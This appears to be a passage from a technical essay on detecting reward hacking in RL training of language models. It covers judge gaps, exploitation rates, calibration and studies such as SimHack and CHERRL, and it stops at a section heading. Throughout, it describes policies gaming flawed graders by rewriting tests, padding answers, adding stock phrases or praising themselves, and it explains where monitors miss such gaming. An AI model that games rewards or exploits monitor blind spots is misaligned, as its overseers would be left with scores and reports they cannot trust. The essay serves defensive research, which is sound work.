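In the worked example, a log-linear curve through the scores at 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours rises by 0.093 with each doubling, so it predicts 0.641 at 16,000. The sigmoid predicts 0.592. The two curves differ by at most 0.015 in the early window but by 0.049 at 16,000, which is almost the size of the larger fault in the table. If an engineer used the sigmoid to test a healthy run that followed the log-linear curve, the residuals would look like that fault.

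Cheng and colleagues also found that maths benchmarks mostly followed the predictions, while coding and planning benchmarks often departed from them. Single benchmarks were less stable than the average of several. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts on an easier task, using held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. These results are a reason for a monitor to use held-out prompts of this kind and average over many of them.

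Early scores may reveal little about the ceiling. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Cheng and colleagues' sigmoid fit had a ceiling of 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. The score at step 200 was 0.367, so the policy could still gain about 0.12 under the first fit but only about 0.01 under the second. For the maths run on the same benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 1.0, the highest value the procedure allowed.

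Shen, Li and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They trained small language models on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the policy found every correct move and 0 otherwise. Within the compute available, the ceiling A was "weakly identified", meaning that very different ceilings fitted the data about equally well. Only the runs with their 20-million-parameter models went on long enough to level off. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

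Shen and colleagues therefore used the log-linear curve, and they show how it follows from the sigmoid. Over a short stretch, any smooth curve is close to its tangent. For the sigmoid, the slope of the tangent, in score gained per tenfold increase in compute, is:

2.3 × B × (share of the total gain already made) × (gain still to come)

In the worked example, the slope is 0.36 at 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.23 at 8,000 and 0.08 at 16,000. It is small at the start, when the policy has made little of its gain, and again near the ceiling. In the middle, it changes slowly enough for a straight line to fit well. Scores from that middle stretch contain little information about where the curve will bend, but a drift test run beyond it depends on the location of the bend.

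### How much do runs of one recipe differ?

If the early part of a run doesn't predict its later course well enough, an engineer could use complete earlier runs instead. The baseline would be the average curve of several runs with the same recipe, and the spread between them would set the margin.

The forecast applies only if the recipe stays the same. When Khatri and colleagues enlarged the batch from 768 answers to 2,048, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 and Cmid rose from 2,542 to 10,909. If both runs started at 0.30, their curves would give scores at 8,000 GPU-hours of 0.58 for the smaller batch and 0.43 for the larger, although the model was the same size and the problems came from the same dataset.

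Even when every run uses the same recipe, a few runs don't show the full range of healthy scores. Suppose there are three healthy reference runs and a fourth, equally healthy run is started. At any given checkpoint, the new run has a one-in-four chance of scoring highest and the same chance of scoring lowest, so it falls outside the range of the other three half the time. With n reference runs the probability is 2/(n + 1), so ten runs bring it down to 18%, and it takes 39 to reach 5%. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, 39 runs would use 624,000 GPU-hours, more than 1.5 times the 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues report for their whole study.

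*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) includes enough repeated runs to measure this kind of variation directly. Its dataset contains 325 runs in 33 settings, all with small Qwen3 models trained to solve programming problems. The researchers deliberately left flaws in the tests. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called `run_tests` but didn't show it, so the model could write its own version that accepted wrong code. When this trick worked, it earned as much reward as a correct solution.

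Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit the flaw. To see how well real runs predict other real runs, they randomly split the ten runs of each of eight recipes into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. Across 100 such splits, one group's median differed from the other's by 23.5% on average. For a recipe in which the most easily hacked prompts came last, the average difference was 44.5%.

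A single run is usually further from the typical onset than a median of five is, so an engineer comparing one new run with five old ones should expect even larger differences. These percentages describe when hacking takes over, not the reward at a given step, so they can't be converted directly into a margin on the score. But because a hack earned full reward in these experiments, a run that began hacking early would also have a different reward curve.

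SimHack is a simulator that replaces most of the compute-heavy runs. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the flaw or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws some answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all prompts using rules learned from real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then simulated 100 runs for each of the eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model.

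The chess study supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues predicted the reward curve of each of 36 runs from the other 35, using the model's size and how well it had learned from the human games. The typical error was between 0.010 and 0.019, about the size of the margin on A. When they predicted the largest model's runs using only runs of smaller models, the error rose to 0.048. An engineer who uses a baseline from smaller models could therefore miss a fault of 0.05.

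Reference runs also have to be free of the fault being tested for. Hacking took over in many of Deng and colleagues' runs. An average reward curve from such runs would include the extra reward from hacking, so a new run that hacked on the same schedule would look healthy. Deng and colleagues could tell hacks from correct solutions because they had a full set of tests that the policy could not change. Open-ended questions have no such tests, so the engineer would have to check the reference runs some other way before using them.

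### When the score beats the forecast

A large positive residual may come from exploitation, a change in the judge or a real advance that could not be predicted from the early scores. As with an alarm on the mean score, the residual alone is not enough to determine the cause.

Real advances of this kind do happen. The Berkeley maths run stayed closer to the straight line than to the sigmoid, so its later scores tended to be higher than a sigmoid forecast. The maths benchmarks have answer keys, so the policy really was solving more problems. An alarm would have interrupted a run that was going better than expected. In the runs that Deng and colleagues studied, a jump in reward could come entirely from rewritten tests, and the residual would be positive there too.

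The evidence for predictable curves also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. fitted pass rates and benchmark scores, not scores from a training judge. A judge's score includes the judge's errors, and the policy can learn to increase those errors at a different rate than it improves its answers, so the score need not follow a sigmoid even if answer quality does. If exploitation begins inside the early window, the fit includes it as ordinary progress, which raises the predicted ceiling. Later exploitation can also go unnoticed if it keeps the score on the forecast.

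## Comparing two judges: the medical and science rubric experiments

Scoring the same answers with a second, frozen judge can separate better answers from exploitation, which a forecast residual can't do. Real improvement should raise both judges' scores, while exploitation should raise only the training judge's score and so widen the judge gap, the difference between the two scores.

Two studies from overlapping teams at Scale AI measured this in 2026, in training runs on medical and science questions. Both found that the training judge's score kept rising after the quality of the answers had stopped improving. Their data also show that the gap is hard to interpret, because it changes even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

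### Which judges to compare

What the gap measures depends on how the two judges differ.

Some methods update the judge during training. *J-Zero*, for example, trains its judge alongside the policy so that the judge can keep up with better answers. An engineer could then use an earlier snapshot of the judge as the frozen judge and compare the two on the same answers. Any lasting difference between their scores must come from the updates, so the comparison measures how much the judge has changed. The null hypothesis is a gap of zero, however much the policy improves.

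The engineer cannot tell from a nonzero gap whether the judge has become better or worse. *J-Zero* (2026) tests this with a benchmark for judges, on which its judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. To avoid rerunning the old judge, the engineer can store its scores for a fixed set of items, as *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes.

If the training judge never changes, comparing it with a frozen judge measures exploitation. The frozen judge should be a stronger model, preferably from another developer, so that the two disagree mostly where the training judge is wrong. If their disagreement grows during training, the policy may be learning to produce the answers that the training judge overrates.

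Pairing a fixed training judge with an identical copy cannot detect exploitation. Both models give every answer the same score, apart from any randomness in their replies, so the average gap is zero whether the run is healthy or full of exploitation. A snapshot of an updated judge has a similar weakness, because a trick that works on both versions raises both scores.

### Better scores for worse answers

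In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions. They paired a training judge with a stronger frozen one. The training judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria. The frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs at least 20 times as much per token.

Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy's answers to the same 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with rubrics written by physicians. Neither the prompts nor their criteria appeared in training.

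Both scores rose at first. The frozen judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44, and averaged 40.3 points between steps 400 and 600. Over the same period, the average reward on the training prompts was 98%, so the reward curve did not show the problem.

The decline was steeper in science. Yang and colleagues tested the science policy on 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The frozen judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

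Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" model as the frozen judge.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to omit a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. In science, omitting about half the criteria raised the frozen judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% and reduced the gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points. In medicine, the score rose from 28.2% to 30.1% and the gap shrank from 40.3 to 38.4 points.

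A policy can give better answers and still have a larger gap. For a smaller policy with 1.7 billion parameters, omitting about 30% of the medical criteria raised the frozen judge's score from 16.3% to 18.0%, but the gap also grew slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7 points. Nearly all of these configurations were trained only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

### Why the gap shrinks in a healthy run

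Yang and colleagues rejected the explanation that the two judges simply have different standards: "A judge with a fixed bias shifts its curve by a constant." A constant shift cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

The argument is correct for a judge that adds a constant, such as five points, to every answer. But a judge that accepts or rejects individual criteria will accept some that the answer doesn't meet and reject some that it does. As the policy improves, fewer criteria remain unmet, so the judge has fewer chances to wrongly accept one and more chances to wrongly reject one. The gap therefore changes even though the judge is as reliable as before.

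Three numbers describe this:

- p is the true pass rate, or the share of criteria that the answers meet.
- f is the false-positive rate, or the share of unmet criteria that the training judge accepts.
- m is the false-negative rate, or the share of met criteria that it rejects.

The training judge accepts p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f of all criteria. If the frozen judge is always right, its score is p, and the judge gap is:

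gap = f − p(f + m)

Suppose f = 0.20 and m = 0.10. When the answers meet 30% of the criteria, the gap is 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.11. When they meet 60%, it is 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.02. The gap shrinks as the answers meet more criteria, so a healthy run violates the null hypothesis of a constant gap.

A constant gap can even be a bad sign. If the gap were still 0.11 when the answers met 60% of the criteria, and m had not changed, f would have to be 0.425. The training judge would then be accepting more than twice the share of unmet criteria that it accepted before.

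Yang and colleagues' conclusion survives this correction. The training judge's score can also be written as:

training score = f + (1 − f − m) × p

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, uses the same equation. If the error rates are fixed and f + m is below 1, the training score rises and falls with p. Fixed error rates can then change the size of the gap, but they can't move the two scores in opposite directions.

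At step 600, the end of these runs, the frozen judge rejected 51.3% of the medical criteria. The training judge accepted most of those, equal to 41.5% of all criteria, so its false-acceptance rate f was 41.5/51.3, or 0.81. In science, f was 0.80. The medical m was about 0.05, so 1 − f − m was 0.14. At these error rates, meeting another ten percentage points of the criteria would raise the training score by only 1.4 points.

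### Calibrating the gap

Since the gap is supposed to shrink, the engineer needs to know by how much. The equation above is a straight line, so an early, healthy part of the run can supply the answer:

1. Choose an early window and read a sample of answers to check for exploitation.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the training judge's score from the frozen judge's score.
3. At each later checkpoint, put the frozen judge's score into the line and subtract the prediction from the training judge's actual score.

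The null hypothesis for the resulting calibrated gap is that the relation between the two scores stays the same. This holds however much the policy improves, as long as the error rates don't change. In the example, the line is 0.20 + 0.70 × the frozen score. The table compares the two versions of the gap.

| Situation | Frozen score | Training score | Judge gap | Calibrated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
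| Early window | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Better answers, same error rates | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Better answers, but f rises to 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.11 | +0.09 |
| No improvement, and f rises to 0.425 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.27 | +0.16 |
| Worse answers, same error rates | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 |

The relation between the two scores is still a straight line if the frozen judge also makes errors at fixed rates, because its score is then a straight line in p too. Gao and colleagues derived a similar result for numerical scores. If the gold scores are normally distributed and the training score adds independent, normally distributed noise to them, the expected gold score rises in a straight line with the training score.

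The line can be hard to fit because the scores may not move much in an early window. Suppose the frozen score rises evenly from 0.30 to 0.40 over seven checkpoints, and the training score varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.01. The fitted line then has a standard error of about 0.03 when extended to a frozen score of 0.60. The fault in the third row of the table would be only about three times that standard error.

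The individual verdicts give a more precise estimate. The engineer can calculate f as the fraction of criteria rejected by the frozen judge that the training judge accepts, and m as the same fraction among criteria the frozen judge accepts. One checkpoint with 1,000 answers and 12 criteria per answer supplies 12,000 pairs of verdicts. If 70% of the criteria are unmet and the verdicts are independent, f has a standard error of about 0.004. Verdicts on the same answer are probably correlated, so the real error would be larger, but the engineer no longer has to wait for the policy to improve before fitting the line.

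Editing the training judge's instructions may also move the calibrated gap, so an alarm does not prove exploitation. Comparing the judge's scores with its earlier scores on the same answers would show whether the edit moved the gap.

A harder problem is that f can rise because the policy has become more capable. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models could check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On maths problems, the open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

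Nobody had trained either model to exploit this judge. Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models can build a consistent argument on one early error. If a policy's errors changed in this way during training, the early calibration would become outdated and the calibrated gap would rise even though the run was making real progress. Zhou and colleagues compared finished models rather than following one through training, so the size of this effect within a run is unknown.

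The frozen judge's score helps interpret such an alarm. If the score is still rising, harder-to-spot mistakes are a plausible explanation for the alarm. If it is falling, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, the policy is probably getting worse. This interpretation is unreliable if the policy learns to write answers that mislead both judges.

### Why both judges should score the same answers

Answers vary widely in quality and prompts vary in difficulty, so if each judge scored a different sample, the gap between their scores would partly depend on which answers and prompts each received. When both score the same answers, a difficult prompt lowers both scores and much of its effect on the gap cancels out.

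Having both judges score the same answers helps more when they agree more closely about which answers are better. Suppose each judge's scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correlation between the judges is 0.8. With 1,000 answers per judge, the gap between their mean scores has a standard deviation of 0.011 if they score different answers and 0.005 if they score the same ones. Judges scoring different answers would each need to score 5,000 to match that precision.

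The prompts should also stay the same across checkpoints, because error rates depend on difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A harder set of prompts would therefore raise m and move the calibrated gap, even if the judge and the policy stayed the same.

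Missing scores can undo the pairing. If the frozen judge returned no verdict on some very long answers, its average would exclude them while the training judge's average still included them. The engineer should drop those answers from both averages. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training, applies this rule across many versions of a policy by limiting its main comparisons to the 3,140 of 3,671 questions for which every version had a valid score.

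### The exploitation rate

The judge gap covers all the credit the policy has ever gained. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked only at new credit to see what the policy is currently learning.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, trained on medical and science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel had three frozen judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts.

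A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges reject. If 100 equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
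| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to small models. But they trained each configuration only once, so they do not know how much the rate would vary between identical runs.

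When the exploitation rate is used to test for drift, the null hypothesis is that the rate stays constant, but a constant rate can still be bad. In the science run with the weak judge, the panel rejected 63% of new credits at the first measurement, and a test for a rise would use that figure as its baseline. The engineer needs to look at the starting level as well as the trend.

To find out why the training judges were wrong, the researchers also used another model to classify 53,447 incorrect credits. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsaid. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy was producing more errors of the same kinds rather than new ones.

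HealthBench, the full benchmark from which HealthBench-Hard comes, provided a separate check, graded by GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member. Under the weak judge, the score on 1,000 fixed questions rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of the gain (the paper's text gives 25%). Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. An independent grader therefore found the same difference between the runs, but a drop of 0.015 in a single run is modest evidence that the policy was getting worse.

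### Could chance raise the exploitation rate?

A criterion can be newly credited even when the policy hasn't improved, because the policy writes a fresh answer at every checkpoint and the judge may accept one after rejecting the last. Early in training, learning produces many more new credits than these random flips do. When learning slows, the flips make up a larger share of new credits.

Suppose that chance produces 100 new credits between two checkpoints, of which 70 are wrong, and learning produces 200, of which 40 are wrong. The exploitation rate is 110/300, or 37%. If learning later produces only 20 new credits, of which 4 are wrong, and chance produces the same numbers as before, the rate rises to 74/120, or 62%, although neither source has become less accurate.

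Mahmoud and colleagues' published error rates allow a rough estimate of whether 70% of chance credits could realistically be wrong, but the rates need converting first. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria, whereas in the gap formula f is a share of the unmet criteria and m is a share of the met ones.

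The panel gave the untrained policy credit for about 25% of the criteria, so f is about 10.3/75 = 0.14 and m is about 6.8/25 = 0.27. Putting the published figures into the formula without this conversion would give a gap of 6.0 points before training, instead of the real gap of 10.3 − 6.8 = 3.5 points.

In the extreme case, learning has stopped and the judge makes its errors at random, independently at each checkpoint. Of every 1,000 criteria, 750 are unmet, and the judge newly accepts about 89 of them. It also newly accepts about 50 of the 250 that are met. The exploitation rate is then 89/139, or 64%, almost exactly where the medical run ended.

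Two of the study's other results suggest that chance isn't the main explanation. When the weak judge was used for training, its score kept rising until close to the end of training, while the panel's score levelled off. Random flips could not have caused that rise, because they remove as many credits as they add.

The run with the strong judge supports the same conclusion. The same calculation gives 62% for that judge, but its actual rate never exceeded 21%, even after the policy's HealthBench score had levelled off. Its errors were probably much less random than the calculation assumes. A judge that misreads a criterion at one checkpoint is likely to misread it again at the next, and the repeated error doesn't count as a new credit.

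Chance may still account for part of the rise. An engineer could measure how much by having one checkpoint answer every prompt twice, then treating the first set of answers as "before" and the second as "after". Any newly credited criteria would come from chance alone. Repeating this late in training would show what exploitation rate to expect when the policy is learning nothing.

### A flaw in the rubric

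Both judges usually grade against the same rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, they can agree perfectly while the answers get worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical run with the strong training judge, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. They asked the panel to compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material was the easiest way to gain points.

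*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came closer to a test that would detect this, by scoring answers against criteria that training never used. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions in three separate runs, with Doubao-mini as the judge. They then gave it two scores, one based on detailed rubrics of the same kind as in training and the other on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

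The frozen judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria. Over training, the score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

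A second judge, Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, also gave the trained policy a lower score on the physicians' criteria, but the score fell only from 78.0% to 69.8%. An engineer who chose a frozen judge from that family would have seen a loss of about 8 points instead of 28.

These figures are also a real example of how fixed error rates affect the gap. The difference between the two judges' scores on the physicians' criteria grew from 24 to 44 points. The share of criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% to 44–46% in the three runs. Both changes look like growing exploitation of judges in the Doubao family.

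But DeepSeek also rejected far more criteria after training, about 74% compared with 46% before. Doubao-lite accepted roughly 60% of the criteria that DeepSeek rejected before training and between 59% and 62% of those it rejected afterwards, so Doubao-lite's false-positive rate hardly changed. (The false-positive rates are approximate because the scores and the counts cover slightly different sets of criteria.) The gap widened because the answers met fewer of the criteria, as in the last row of the earlier table.

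A calibrated gap between these two judges would have stayed close to zero in all three runs and raised no alarm. But the frozen judge's score on the physicians' criteria had fallen by half, so an engineer needs to monitor that score alongside the calibrated gap and include some criteria that were not in the training rubrics.

### A check that needs no second judge

Three strong judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. It measures how far the policy's normal answers are from the ones it writes when it can see the rubric.

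At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions, and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Suppose the average log-probability of a token (a word or part of a word) is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, a gap of −0.20. A typical token then has a probability of about 45% without the rubric and 55% with it. If the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap shrinks towards zero.

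For a drift test, the null hypothesis would be that the gap does not widen. This hypothesis stays true while the policy learns to meet the rubric and after learning levels off. Under the weak training judges, the gap closed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again. Under the strong judges, it kept closing until the last checkpoint. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak judges' scores were highest at or near the end of training.

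The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble the normal ones. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those answers in both runs with weak judges. In the medical run, these answers' average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, far above the policy's normal score, which never reached 0.40. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers grew most in the runs with weak judges, where the gap stopped closing.

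This signal has the same weakness as two judges that share a rubric, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

A stall is also ambiguous, because a policy that has learned all it can will stop closing the gap even if it isn't exploiting anything. The position of the peak shows when quality stopped improving, which may be long after exploitation began. Measuring that delay requires runs in which the onset of exploitation is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the training judge.

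## A test bed where the start of reward hacking is known: CHERRL

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows when the policy began to exploit one of the judge's biases. The true quality of open-ended answers is unknown, and a training judge usually has several biases at once, so even a careful reader may be unable to identify the step.

Researchers often ask experts to mark the changes in a series, but experts disagree. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) showed each chart of software performance to five people with experience in the field. Of the 5,815 changes that at least one person marked as suspicious, all five agreed on only 618, or 11%. The alternatives are not much better. Van den Burg (2020) reports in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* that researchers typically test detectors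 on simulated data and on a few familiar series with unreliable markings.

Wang and colleagues gave a training judge a flaw they had chosen and counted how often the policy exploited it. They call this setup CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL.

### A judge with a flaw added on purpose

In CHERRL, a clean judge grades each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another judge checks only whether the answer has one superficial feature. If it does, the reward rises by 0.5:

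reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 therefore earns 1.1 if it has the feature. Adding one stock phrase can increase the reward as much as raising the clean score from 0.3 to 0.8.

Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with detailed requirements. Both judges used the larger model Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers chose four features:

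- **Wording:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone:** blessings and other warm closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** claims that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

Each run rewarded one feature on one dataset, which makes eight runs.

### What the gap measures

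If the clean judge serves as the frozen judge, its score appears on both sides of the judge gap and cancels out:

judge gap = mean reward − mean clean score = 0.5 × share of answers with the feature

This gap does not shrink as the answers improve, unlike the gap between two judges with fixed error rates. It is above zero even without reward hacking, because some answers have the feature before training starts. A medical answer, for example, may well end with "feel free to ask". If 5% of answers have the feature, the gap starts at 0.025. As long as that share stays the same, the flaw adds only a constant shift of the kind Yang and colleagues described.

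The cancellation hides any exploitation of the clean judge's own errors, as it does with two identical judges. To check this judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, in absolute terms. That is fairly close, but it doesn't show whether the judge began scoring too high late in training.

The gap can also widen innocently. If good answers tend to have the feature, it becomes more common as the policy learns to write good answers, even without a bonus. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps, before exploitation began, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

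odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in other answers

The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between the feature and success, and a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. In the six runs that later showed exploitation, the ratios ranged from 0.53 to 1.09.

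Suppose that 10% of unsuccessful answers have the feature and the odds ratio stays fixed while the policy improves:

| Odds ratio | Gap when 30% of answers succeed | Gap when 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (lowest in CHERRL) | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 1.09 (highest in CHERRL) | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| 3 (hypothetical) | 0.073 | 0.110 |

Innocent widening is therefore a minor problem in CHERRL. With an odds ratio of 1.09, the gap could widen by at most 0.011, even if the policy went from always failing to always succeeding. But for a feature with an odds ratio of 3, ordinary learning could widen the gap by almost 0.04.

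An engineer who suspects a feature can measure its odds ratio early in a run, but small departures from 1 are weak evidence. For the format feature on VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset of reward hacking with two signals, which must both pass a threshold at the same step. The signals are the judge gap and the share of high-scoring answers (reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature. Text-matching rules, not the judge, detect the feature in these answers. They average both signals over five steps centered on the step in question.

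Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so CHERRL uses three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset. The reference onset is the most frequent candidate, or the earliest if several tie. The interval runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

The prevalence threshold is probably the easier one to pass. An answer with the feature reaches a reward of 0.99 with a clean score of only 0.49, while an answer without it needs a clean score of 0.99. Suppose 10% of answers have the feature, half of all answers have a clean score of at least 0.49, and 10% reach 0.99. If the feature is unrelated to quality, 36% of high-scoring answers have it, which passes every prevalence threshold. The gap is only 0.05, so the gap threshold would decide the date.

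Six of the eight runs showed exploitation:

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

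Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio goes with an earlier onset. The researchers' explanation is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. Three runs per dataset are weak evidence for this, especially since Deng and colleagues found that the onset varies considerably between repeated runs of the same recipe.

Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers to test whether people could recognise the features reliably. The answers came from before, around and after the onset in four runs, and the labellers did not know which step each one came from. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades on a three-grade scale. They agreed much more than the experts who marked performance charts, probably because finding a named feature in a text is easier than finding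 a change in a noisy curve.

The reference onset is still a convention. By the time the gap reaches 0.08, 16% of all answers have the feature. If the share started at 5%, a sensitive test could raise an alarm well before the "onset", and that alarm shouldn't count as false.

### Gradual onsets and tests for a jump

On HealthBench, the wording run passed all 12 pairs of thresholds between steps 91 and 95. The format run on VerInstruct passed them between steps 301 and 443. Prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps in the wording run, but took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% in the format run.

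The format was probably harder for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster, as the same rise in prevalence took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Many drift tests are designed to detect a sudden jump in the mean. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, measured how such tests perform when the mean changes slowly. In 30 simulated streams, the mean fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 over 100 steps, with noise of 0.05. Two methods designed for jumps raised an alarm 53 to 65 steps after the fall began, while a model designed for gradual change took 22 or 23. That model had a considerable advantage because Browne gave it the rate of change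 to within 10%, and it took longer when the rate was specified less precisely. An engineer watching for an unknown form of exploitation has no such estimate of the rate.

CUSUM can detect a slow rise too. Suppose each step produces 256 answers and 5% have the feature, so noise gives the judge gap a standard deviation of about 0.007. The usual advice then gives an allowance of 0.0035 and a threshold of 0.035. If the gap took the whole interval to climb from 0.08 to 0.12, it grew by 0.01 a step in the wording run and about 0.0003 a step in the format run. If the gap started at its healthy level and rose at these rates without further noise, CUSUM would raise an alarm after 3 steps at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one.

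A 27-step delay is much longer than a 3-step one, but the gap would have widened by only 0.008. This works only if the baseline stays fixed, because updating it would hide the slow rise, as refitting a forecast does.

A gradual onset also makes the detection delay ambiguous. In the format run, an alarm at step 400 would come 99 steps after the reference onset but still fall inside the interval. Wang and colleagues therefore report a detector's distance from both the reference onset and the interval.

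### How much the answers suffered

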